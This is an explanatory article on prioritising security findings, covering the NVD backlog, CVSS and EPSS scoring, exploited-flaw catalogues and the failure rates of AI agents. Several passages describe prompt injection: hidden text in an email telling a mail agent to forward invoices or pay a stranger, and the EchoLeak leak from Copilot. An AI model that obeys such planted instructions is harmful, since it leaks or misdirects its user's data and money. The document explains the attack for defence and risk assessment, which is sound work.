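# Ranking security risks by severity and frequency, and the blast radius of AI agents

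## Why security findings have to be ranked

Security risk ranking means deciding which of an organisation's security problems to fix first, which to fix later and which to leave alone. Banks, hospitals, software companies and government agencies all do it, because nearly all of them know of more weaknesses than their staff can repair. They usually estimate how much harm a weakness could do and how likely that harm is, then combine the two estimates. Organisations have recently begun to run AI systems that read mail, write code and change records with little supervision, which makes it more urgent to consider how much else one failure can affect.

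### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude AI models have found. One of them, in the workplace messaging program Rocket.Chat, let an attacker bypass the login completely and gain administrator permissions. A finding is broader than a vulnerability and includes any reported security weakness or unsafe behaviour that someone must decide whether to fix. A report of the Rocket.Chat flaw is a finding, and so is a tester's note that a shop's chatbot reads out other customers' addresses. Many findings turn out not to describe a vulnerability, but it takes work to establish that.

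An alert is a signal, usually from monitoring software, that something suspicious may be happening now, such as one employee's account logging in from Oslo and Singapore within ten minutes. The explanation is often harmless. But if a thief has the password and is copying the customer list, the company has an incident, an event that is doing harm or has already done it. Triage means deciding the order in which to handle findings, alerts or incidents. A team that arrives on Monday to sixty alerts and opens the one about the payroll server first is doing triage.

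An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) pursues a goal by calling tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent might handle the mail of a small firm. When the owner asks it to deal with the day's invoices, it opens the inbox, reads the messages and drafts replies. Each request it makes to another program, such as "fetch the unread messages", is a tool call. To make these calls, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. In this example, the credential is the token that opens the firm's mailbox.

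A stranger could send the firm a message containing a line of white text on a white background that tells the reader to forward every invoice to an outside address. A person would not notice the line, but the agent reads it with the rest of the message and may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The rule of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents, is to give a user, program or agent only the access its task needs. An agent that only summarises mail needs permission to read messages but not to send them, and without permission to send, it could not have forwarded the invoices.

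### The database that stopped trying to keep up

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which the MITRE corporation maintains with US government sponsorship, has kept a public register of software flaws since 1999. It gives each flaw it accepts an identifier, such as CVE-2026-29198 for the Rocket.Chat flaw, and people in the field call the entries CVEs. An entry need contain little more than a description. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, operates the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each entry within about an hour. NVD analysts then add what a defender needs to act on it: a severity score, a category of weakness, and a machine-readable list of affected products. Automated tools match that list against the products an organisation runs. NIST calls the analysts' work enrichment.

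On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up its long-standing aim of enriching every entry. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but this was still not enough. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of incident responders, counted 49,972 new CVEs in 2025. Volume in the first three months of 2026 was nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025.

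NIST now gives priority to entries in three categories, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out:

- flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps of flaws that attackers have already used;
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software" as Executive Order 14028 defines it, which covers, among other things, software that runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data.

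Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that operating systems, web browsers, identity systems and backup tools all count as critical. NIST still adds every other entry to the database, but labels it lowest priority and sets no date for enrichment. It also moved every backlogged entry that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and will consider those entries as resources allow. NIST no longer routinely writes its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one.

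NIST sorts flaws mainly by what kind of software has them and who uses it. None of its three categories is a severity score. NIST reasons that flaws in other software may hit the affected systems hard but generally carry less systemic risk. This will sometimes rank a serious flaw too low, as NIST concedes: "These criteria may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE." For example, a flaw in a booking system used by private clinics but not by federal agencies could be ruinous for the clinics and still get the lowest priority. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a particular entry to be moved up.

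The backlog had causes besides volume. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces it to February 2024, when the contract for the analysts lapsed and processing nearly stopped. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog instead grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The inspectors also found that the database had no strategic plan and that analysts spent part of their time on other work.

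They also estimated that a fully trained team with no other duties could have handled around 5,300 entries a month, or about 64,000 a year, well above the number that arrived in 2025. Better management might well have let the NVD keep up that year. It could not have done so in 2026, when new CVEs passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

A priority list doesn't guarantee that anyone works through it in order. NIST had one before April 2026 that included the known exploited flaws. The inspectors checked whether NIST had taken more than one weekday to enrich each of 226 flaws added to the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025. It was late on 34% of them.

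### More findings, the same number of people

In February, FIRST's median forecast for 2026 was about 59,000 CVEs, though it called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". By June it had raised the forecast to about 66,000. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of the rise to AI tools that search code for flaws on their own. Some of the rise came from two organisations that catalogue flaws, which had been adding old records. To filter out noisy submissions, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted only the CVEs reported by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. In June 2026 these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities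 by itself. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the jump, and that a surge of interest in looking for bugs may explain some of the rest.

Anthropic's dashboard shows what happens to such findings afterwards. The company uses its models to look for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. It reports what they find to the maintainers who look after each project's code, many of whom are volunteers.

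| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The rows are not successive subsets, because 3,225 of the reported findings went to maintainers without the firms' check. Even so, more than 31,000 candidates had not been through outside review, and Anthropic names human triage as the step that limits the rate. About 12% of the findings reported to maintainers had a patch.

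The true figure may be lower. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger Anthropic publishes beside the dashboard and found only 217 entries marked as fixed, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared.

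This is partly because patches take time and many of the reports were only weeks old. The ledger had grown from 2,736 entries in September to 7,349. But older reports were not being patched quickly either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) made the same comparison in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Two months later, the dashboard showed 208 more and the ledger 15 more. By either count, patches did not keep pace with new findings.

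Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, says in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a single report takes hours to days. Better reports take longer because a polished, technically correct account of a bug can still be wrong about whether it is a security problem. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. In early November he said that Anthropic had sent him 45 reports. He had analysed 34 by then, and according to Poireault, 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

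That contrasts with the 94.2% of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as valid. Curl is one project, and an unusually well-audited one, so its results may not carry over to others. The two figures also measure different things. The firms judge whether a bug is real, and Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Those cases matter to a maintainer deciding how to spend the week. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which supplies encryption to much other software, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

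Large companies with paid security teams coped better. Oracle patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year before, and Google fixed 433 in one Chrome update, up from 11 in the equivalent 2025 update, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google's own staff had found 401 of the 433. But a patch protects customers only once they install it, and 1,449 patches are a long list for Oracle's customers to work through. The security vendor Tuskira studied this delay for flaws that Anthropic's models had found in the spring. It estimated that a company has a working fix in place three to five months after the private report, partly because patches can break things and companies have to test them first, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

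Business Standard found that by late July the catalogue of known exploited flaws showed no rise for the year, while the count of discovered flaws was on course to double. The catalogue is a lagging measure, and the same article quotes an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future who says attackers now need 24 hours on average to exploit a flaw, down from 72 the year before. If the pattern holds, most of the new findings could wait without much harm, and the difficulty is identifying the few that cannot.

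Whoever chooses among the findings needs to know how bad a single occurrence of each problem would be, how often to expect one, and how far the damage would spread beyond the part that failed.

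## Severity: how bad one occurrence would be

Severity is how much harm one occurrence of a problem would do. Someone rating the severity of a stolen password assumes the thief already has it and asks what the thief could do next. How often thieves steal passwords is the likelihood. Risk combines severity with likelihood, and urgency is how soon somebody has to act.

A severe flaw need not be urgent. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions from a user's mail and company files, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The flaw, which its discoverers named EchoLeak, let an attacker make Copilot leak chat histories and documents without the user doing anything. But customers didn't need to act, because Microsoft had repaired its own servers in May and there was no evidence of a real attack, according to *Critical vulnerability in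 Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an advisory from the security company Field Effect. A mild problem can also be urgent. Defacing a charity's home page does little lasting harm, but if it is happening now, the charity has to act today.

Severity is also a poor guide to likelihood. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted flaws into bands by a standard severity score and again by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will soon exploit a flaw. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.00. Kappa is 1 when two ratings always match and 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance. The two systems measure different things, so their lack of agreement doesn't mean that either is wrong.

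### Worst case, typical case and average loss

The same event can turn out well or badly, so one finding can have several severities. Suppose a shop has three findings and knows how each would turn out:

- An intruder can wipe the backup server. In 99 cases out of 100 the shop restores a second copy for $2,000. In the other case the second copy is also bad, and the shop loses $5 million.
- A fraudster can change the bank details on one supplier's invoice. This always costs $40,000.
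- A stranger can download the customer list. In 80 cases out of 100 nobody misuses it and the shop spends $10,000 on apology letters. In the other 20 somebody sells it, which costs the shop $600,000.

| Finding | Worst case | Typical case | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup server | $5,000,000 | $2,000 | $51,980 |
| Supplier's invoice | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Customer list | $600,000 | $10,000 | $128,000 |

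The backup server ranks first by worst case, the invoice by typical case and the customer list by average loss. If losing $5 million would close the shop, the owner should examine the backup server closely, whatever its average loss. A large company that suffers hundreds of such events a year can rank by average loss, because its total losses will roughly equal that average times the number of events. The ranking goes wrong when one employee scores risks by worst case and another by typical case, and nobody notices.

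### What CVSS asks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate the severity of a software flaw. A US government advisory council developed it, and FIRST now maintains it. A scorer answers a fixed set of questions, called metrics, and gets a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 or more Critical. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, though many published scores still use version 3.1.

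Every score starts from the base metrics, which describe the flaw itself. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that became public in April 2014, shows how they work. A computer could send a server a short "are you still there?" message and claim that it was much longer than it was. The server sent back as many characters as the sender had claimed, taking the extra ones from whatever lay next to the message in its memory, which sometimes included passwords or the server's private encryption keys.

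| Base metric in version 4.0 | What the scorer has to decide | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Whether the attacker can strike over a network, or must be nearby, logged in or physically present | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get round a built-in defence | Low |
| Attack Requirements | Whether the target must be in some special condition | None |
| Privileges Required | Whether the attacker needs an account first, and how powerful a one | None |
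| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something | None |
| Vulnerable System Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read on the flawed system | High |
| Vulnerable System Integrity | How much the attacker can alter there | None |
| Vulnerable System Availability | How far the attacker can stop it working | None |
| Subsequent System Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability | How far the same three harms reach other systems | None for all three |

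Version 4.0 starts from a table of scores instead of adding up these answers. To build the table, FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to judge which were worse. The calculator finds the group that a set of answers belongs to, then adjusts the score for the exact combination. The software company Mend.io lists Heartbleed's score as 8.7 (High) in *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry it has since updated for version 4.0.

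A scorer can then add two more sets of metrics. The threat metric, Exploit Maturity, records whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether someone has published a demonstration, or neither. The environmental metrics let an organisation state how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability on a particular machine, and correct any base answer that doesn't fit its set-up. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, the calculator assumes the highest severity for any of these metrics left blank. The threat metric doesn't change Heartbleed's score, because attackers did exploit the flaw, as the base score already assumes. If a server holds only public brochures, its owner can lower the score by setting the need for confidentiality to Low. Another firm might know that a key leaked from its server would open the payroll database,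 and can raise the score by changing Subsequent System Confidentiality from None to High.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity", which corresponds roughly to the worst-case column in the shop's table. FIRST says explicitly that the base score does not measure risk, and Rapid7 (2023), a security company, reports that the version 4.0 documents warn against using it alone to assess risk. FIRST also renamed the scores to "reinforce the concept that CVSS is not just the Base score", as quoted in The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, and CVSS-BTE adds the threat and environmental metrics.

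Many organisations rely only on CVSS base metrics, which Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the NVD program, calls "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. Rapid7 explains that the other metrics take time and staff that organisations may prefer to use elsewhere. A vendor's base score is the same for everybody, so it can't account for what is on a particular machine, which only the owner knows.

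### Heartbleed's three scores

Heartbleed scored only 5.0, or Medium, under CVSS version 2, which was in use when the bug appeared. CERT.hr's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry from Croatia's national response team, gives the two subscores behind that rating. Exploitability was 10.0, the maximum, because anyone on the internet could attack without a password. Impact was only 2.9, because the scorers rated the loss of confidentiality Partial and the losses of integrity and availability None.

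Red Hat's *CVE-2014-0160* shows that Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, and the NVD both gave the flaw a 5. The score was low because an attacker got only scraps of memory and could not choose which, and because version 2 of the scoring rules counted only the harm to the machine with the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* notes that stolen keys and passwords could enable further attacks, and that organisations should weigh how sensitive their own data is.

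*CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the same flaw 7.5, or High, under version 3. The score has risen from 5.0 to 7.5 to 8.7 in version 4.0, though the flaw hasn't changed. A company that fixes only flaws rated 7.0 or higher would have left Heartbleed alone in 2014 but fixed it at once under either later version.

### EchoLeak, scored twice

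GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two CVSS 3.1 scores for EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw: 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the NVD. Version 3.1 calculates scores with a formula, so we can see exactly where the two scorers disagreed.

They agreed about how easy the attack was. The attacker works over a network, needs no account, meets no special difficulty and needs no action from the victim. Each answer has a fixed weight, and the formula multiplies them to get the exploitability score:

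8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9

They disagreed about the harm. The NVD judged that an attacker could read a great deal but alter nothing, and could harm nothing outside Copilot's security boundary. The formula counts a High loss of confidentiality as 0.56 and multiplies it by 6.42, which gives an impact score of 3.6. Adding exploitability and rounding up gives 7.5.

Microsoft answered that the attacker could also alter a little data, which counts as 0.22. The formula combines the two losses as 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22), or about 0.66. Microsoft also answered that the harm extended beyond Copilot, which version 3.1 records under a metric called Scope. That answer brings in a steeper impact formula, which gives 4.7, and raises the total by 8%, to 9.3.

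Microsoft's two changes together raised EchoLeak to Critical. With only the small loss of integrity it would have scored 8.2, and with only the change of Scope 8.6, both in the High band.

Microsoft's entry also includes version 3.1's optional temporal metrics, which record that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. Applying them multiplies 9.3 by 0.91 and 0.95, which rounds up to 8.1. Microsoft's full set of metrics therefore gives a rating of High, although the entry and news reports used the label Critical.

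### Do scorers agree?

Disagreements like this are common. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. In the winter of 2020–21, each participant used version 3.1 to score four of eight real security problems from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics.

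On Scope, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed for each of the five flaws tested. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants also disagreed on the other two metrics. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page that runs when someone opens the page. FIRST's examples count opening the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. For a Google Chrome flaw that a malicious PDF could trigger, about 70% rated the attack as coming over the network, and the rest rated it as local.

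Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the problems, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The median assessment took five minutes.

These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement. The researchers chose metrics and flaws that experienced scorers had told them people argue about, and participants had only a paragraph of information. Two of the four problems in the follow-up were missing precautions, such as a server that reveals its version number, and it isn't clear that CVSS suits those at all. But the flaws were well known, and included the top three types on a widely used list of dangerous software weaknesses. Most participants still found CVSS useful.

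Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. The closest work is *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), which compares published scores. The CVE program authorises several hundred organisations, including Microsoft, to register flaws and, if they wish, score them. Among the 43,997 flaws scored under version 3.1 by both the NVD and one of these organisations, the two scores differed for 26,931, or about 61%.

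The same organisation sometimes assessed similar-looking flaws differently, too. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, category of weakness and product. In 75 of them, the flaws had different CVSS answers. For example, on 7 August 2025 two flaws appeared with the same one-line description, "Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) gives one 8.2, High, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) gives the other 6.5, Medium. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the description doesn't include it.

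The NVD, six of the scoring organisations and seven other experts helped Zhang and colleagues explain the differences. Some were mistakes, some came from ambiguous rules, and often the vendor knew things that the public description left out. NVD analysts said they may have to assume the worst when key information is missing. The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2025) includes an example. VulDB, a vulnerability database, had rated one flaw's effect on confidentiality Low, but the NVD rated it High, giving the reason "No limiting factors for confidentiality listed". In other cases both scores were right. If one version of Linux turns on a protection that blocks most attacks, its maker can fairly give a flaw a lower score than the NVD does.

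Agreement seems to be improving. Before 2025, 48% of the organisations typically differed from the NVD on at least one answer per flaw. From February 2025 to March 2026, 16% did. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute part of this improvement to longer descriptions. But the measure counts a flaw as agreed when the NVD has not scored it, and the NVD's backlog was growing over the same months, so some of the apparent agreement may come from unscored flaws.

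### A flaw in an agent has no single score

The base score is supposed to describe qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. Heartbleed fits this description fairly well, because the faulty code leaked memory in the same way on every server that ran it. Prompt injection fits much less well, because the harm depends on what the agent can do after following the hidden instruction.

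The small firm's mail agent could deserve three different scores, depending on its permissions. If it can only read mail, the hidden line achieves almost nothing. If it can also send mail, it can leak every invoice in the inbox, which is a High loss of confidentiality. If the owner has also connected the firm's bank account, a slightly different line could make the agent pay a stranger, which is a High loss of integrity in another system. The model and the weakness are the same in all three cases. The owner can switch between them by ticking a box in the settings, and no software vendor would publish a new score when that happened.

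The vendor of such an agent has no good base score to give. If it scores the worst case, nearly every prompt injection flaw is rated Critical, and the scores no longer help anyone rank them. If it assumes a typical customer, the score is far too low for a firm that connected its bank account. EchoLeak poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because Copilot draws on what its user can open. The same attack could expose merger plans through a finance director's account but little that is sensitive through a new trainee's.

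The environmental metrics are meant for this, and a firm that knows what its agent can do could use them to correct the impact answers. In a survey by Wunder and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of the optional scores, but only 55% used any of them at work.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI shopping agents pay on a person's behalf. They also listed five ways of deploying the agents, which differ, for example, in whether several agents share the same tools. They scored each threat separately for every deployment it applied to, using AIVSS, a scoring system designed for AI. Eight of the 48 threats reached the High band in at least one deployment. To score its own agents this way, a security team would first have to list what each one can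 reach.

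## Frequency: how often it is likely to happen

Frequency is the number of times an event is expected to happen in a stated period or number of uses, such as "ten times a year" or "once per 1,000 messages". It always needs a unit, so "2%" is not a frequency unless the writer specifies 2% of what.

Suppose the small firm's mail agent sends a reply to the wrong person once in every 1,000 messages. The firm gets 50 messages a day, so the agent misdirects about 18 replies a year. If a bank used the same agent for 100,000 messages a day, the agent would misdirect 100 replies a day. It is equally reliable in both places, but it makes far more mistakes at the bank because it handles more messages.

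How often attacks succeed depends on how often somebody tries and how often a try works. A firm might receive two messages a week that contain hidden instructions, or about 100 a year. If the agent obeys 1% of them, the firm should expect about one successful attack a year. A tester can measure that rate before the agent goes live. The number of attempts is harder to know, because attackers decide it.

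Most easily exploited flaws go unused, although people often mistake ease of exploitation for frequency. Attackers did use Heartbleed, which was very easy to exploit, but they gain little from an easy flaw in a program that hardly anyone runs. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) counted more than 130,000 published flaws, about 70% of the total, that an attacker could exploit without an account. In December 2022, sensors recorded attempts to exploit only 5.1% of them.

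The number of past incidents is often the best evidence of how often something is likely to happen, but the future rate can differ. A shop that opened in March and has had no thefts by June may still have some later. A shop that had ten thefts last year may have fewer this year if it has since bought a lock.

### Forecasting attacks on software flaws

The usual forecast for software flaws is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days and that a sensor will record the attempt. The company Empirical Security generates the scores, and FIRST publishes new ones daily for free.

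A few security companies supply the attack records, using sensors on their customers' networks to log which flaws attackers try to exploit each day. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The model learns which features of a flaw tend to go with attempts, including its vendor, age, words in its description, CVSS answers, and whether someone has published code that exploits it.

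To test version 3, its developers trained it on data up to the end of October 2022, had it score every flaw as of 1 December, and then checked which flaws attackers had tried to exploit by 30 December. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, attackers should try to exploit about 30 of every 100 flaws that score 0.30 within the month, and the observed shares were close to the predicted ones. The developers also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.016, where 0 is perfect. That is good, but a low score was easy to get because attackers tried to exploit only about 4% of flaws that month. Giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04.

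An EPSS score covers all monitored networks together, so it doesn't give one company's chance of an attack. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of several years of EPSS data, found that half of all exploited flaws reached no more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% of them reached more than 10% of organisations. A flaw can therefore score 0.9 and still be unlikely to be used against a particular dentist's office. The score also leaves out how much harm an attack would do and what defences the organisation has.

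The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores all of the more than 318,000 published CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company grades its models on how well they rank attacked flaws above the rest. A random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. On data from May 2026, version 4 got 0.514 and version 5 got 0.633.

### What patching by forecast saves

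Three measures describe how well a patching rule works. Effort is the share of all published flaws that the rule tells a team to fix. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule includes. Efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that went to attacked flaws. If attackers are using 100 flaws and a team fixes 50, including 20 of those 100, its coverage is 20% and its efficiency is 40%.

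The version 3 test compared several rules on the attacks of December 2022:

| Fix every flaw that | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores 9.1 or more on CVSS | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| falls in the top 15% or so by EPSS | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| scores 0.36 or more on EPSS | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

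EPSS covered nearly three times as many attacked flaws as CVSS for the same amount of work. The amount of work matters because companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in an average month, according to research the same paper cites.

A simpler rule is to fix every flaw that scores 7.0 or more on CVSS. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* tested that rule in 2025 on about 239,000 flaws. Teams following it would have fixed 50.7% of them, or roughly 121,000, to cover 74.6% of the attacked ones, and only about 6% of the fixes would have gone to flaws under attack. With an EPSS threshold that gave about the same coverage, teams would have fixed 6% of the flaws, or about 14,000, and 47% of the fixes would have gone to flaws under attack.

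These results are strong evidence for EPSS as a forecast, with some limits. CVSS base scores aren't designed to predict attacks, so EPSS was always likely to predict them better. The people who build EPSS also ran the tests. FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model's code, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* points out, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work.

Coverage also counts flaws regardless of the harm each could cause. A rule that catches 90% of attacked flaws could miss the one that would put the company out of business. EPSS scores alone aren't enough for a shop to choose between fixing a flaw in its payment server that scores 0.05 and one in its events calendar that scores 0.20.

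### Flaws that attackers have already used

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue leaves out some flaws that attackers have used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds an exploited flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, matters to the US government or to critical infrastructure, and has a fix or workaround. These criteria help explain why the catalogue covered only 5.9% of the attacked flaws in the table. It had 1,228 entries in December 2024, when there were about 260,000 CVEs, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a proposal published by NIST.

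A catalogue entry is good evidence that attackers find a flaw worth exploiting, but it doesn't show how often they exploit it. A flaw that attackers used for one week in 2022 has the same status as one they use every day, and entries are normally permanent. Cyentia found that about a third of exploitation activity periodically goes dormant.

EPSS has the opposite weakness, in that its scores are too low for flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its developers leave this history out of the model's inputs because including it made the model rely too heavily on past attacks and get worse at predicting new ones. The EPSS documentation tells users to trust evidence of an attack over the score. SecurityBrief reports that FIRST recommends using both EPSS and the CISA catalogue.

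But a flaw may have been attacked without anybody adding it to a list. Mell and Spring proposed a way to estimate the chance of that from old EPSS scores. Divide the time since the flaw's first score into 30-day windows, and take the EPSS score at the start of each one, p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance that nobody attacked in a window is 1 minus its score. Multiplying these gives the chance that nobody attacked in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that somebody did:

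LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

LEV stands for likely exploited vulnerabilities. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces its score in proportion.

One of their examples is a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for WordPress websites. Over 20 windows from May 2023 to December 2024, its EPSS score was usually about 0.05 and never higher than 0.16, but the formula gives it a LEV of 0.70. Mell and Spring suggest ranking each flaw by the highest of its current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on a list of exploited flaws. That would raise the SupportCandy flaw's score from 0.08 to at least 0.70.

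LEV is only as accurate as the EPSS scores it combines. Mell and Spring call LEV a lower bound, because a flaw that attackers have used once is more likely to be used again than EPSS predicts. But if EPSS overrates a flaw one month, it will probably overrate it the next month too, and combining 20 such scores makes the error larger. Mell and Spring say that LEV's margin of error is unknown because no public record of attacks is good enough to check it, and that NIST was looking for companies with suitable data.

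LEV can't replace the catalogue either, because a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 included no more than 60% of the flaws that CISA knew attackers had used. Most flaws have a very low LEV, but there are so many that attackers will still use a fair number of them.

All of these tools work from the CVE list, so they miss any flaw that has no record there. According to Empirical Security, on 5 October 2026 at least 1,983 flaws were already public and had a CVE identifier but no record on the list. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, notes that mistakes in how a system is set up get no EPSS score. That leaves out much of what can go wrong with an AI agent. For example, when the owner of a small firm ticks the box that lets the mail agent send messages, that choice adds risk but gets no CVE.

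### Estimating a rate from tests

Without past data, a team can estimate an agent's failure rate by running it many times and counting the failures. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction in 10 of 1,000 test messages, the estimated rate is 1% per attempt.

An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time can still be likely to succeed overall, because an attacker can usually try more than once. The probability that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

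| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

The small firm that receives 100 hostile messages a year is in the third row. It should expect one successful attack a year on average, but it has a 37% chance of having none in a given year. After such a year, the owner might conclude that the agent is safe, though the rate hasn't changed.

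"Independent" means that the outcome of one try doesn't change the probability that the next one succeeds. Real attacks are rarely independent. If an agent reliably recognises a particular wording, sending it 100 times is little better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the message may need far fewer than 100 tries. The 63% is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the true figure could be well above or below it.

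Now suppose the agent passes every test. Zero failures in 1,000 runs doesn't mean a rate of zero, because an agent that fails once in 5,000 runs would usually pass too. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, ask which rate would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If the agent failed more than 0.3% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. Statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no runs fail, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. At 10,000 runs a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30 failures a day.

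The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails no more than once a day, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing alone can therefore rarely establish how often very rare and very harmful failures happen.

The failure rate is still uncertain when a test does turn up failures. Three failures in 1,000 runs give an estimate of 0.3%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.8%. A team that reports only the 0.3% could get more than twice as many failures as it planned for.

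These bounds also assume that the test runs resemble real use. Testing an agent on a thousand polite messages from ordinary customers doesn't measure how it handles a hostile one.

### Rates from 8,600 real sessions

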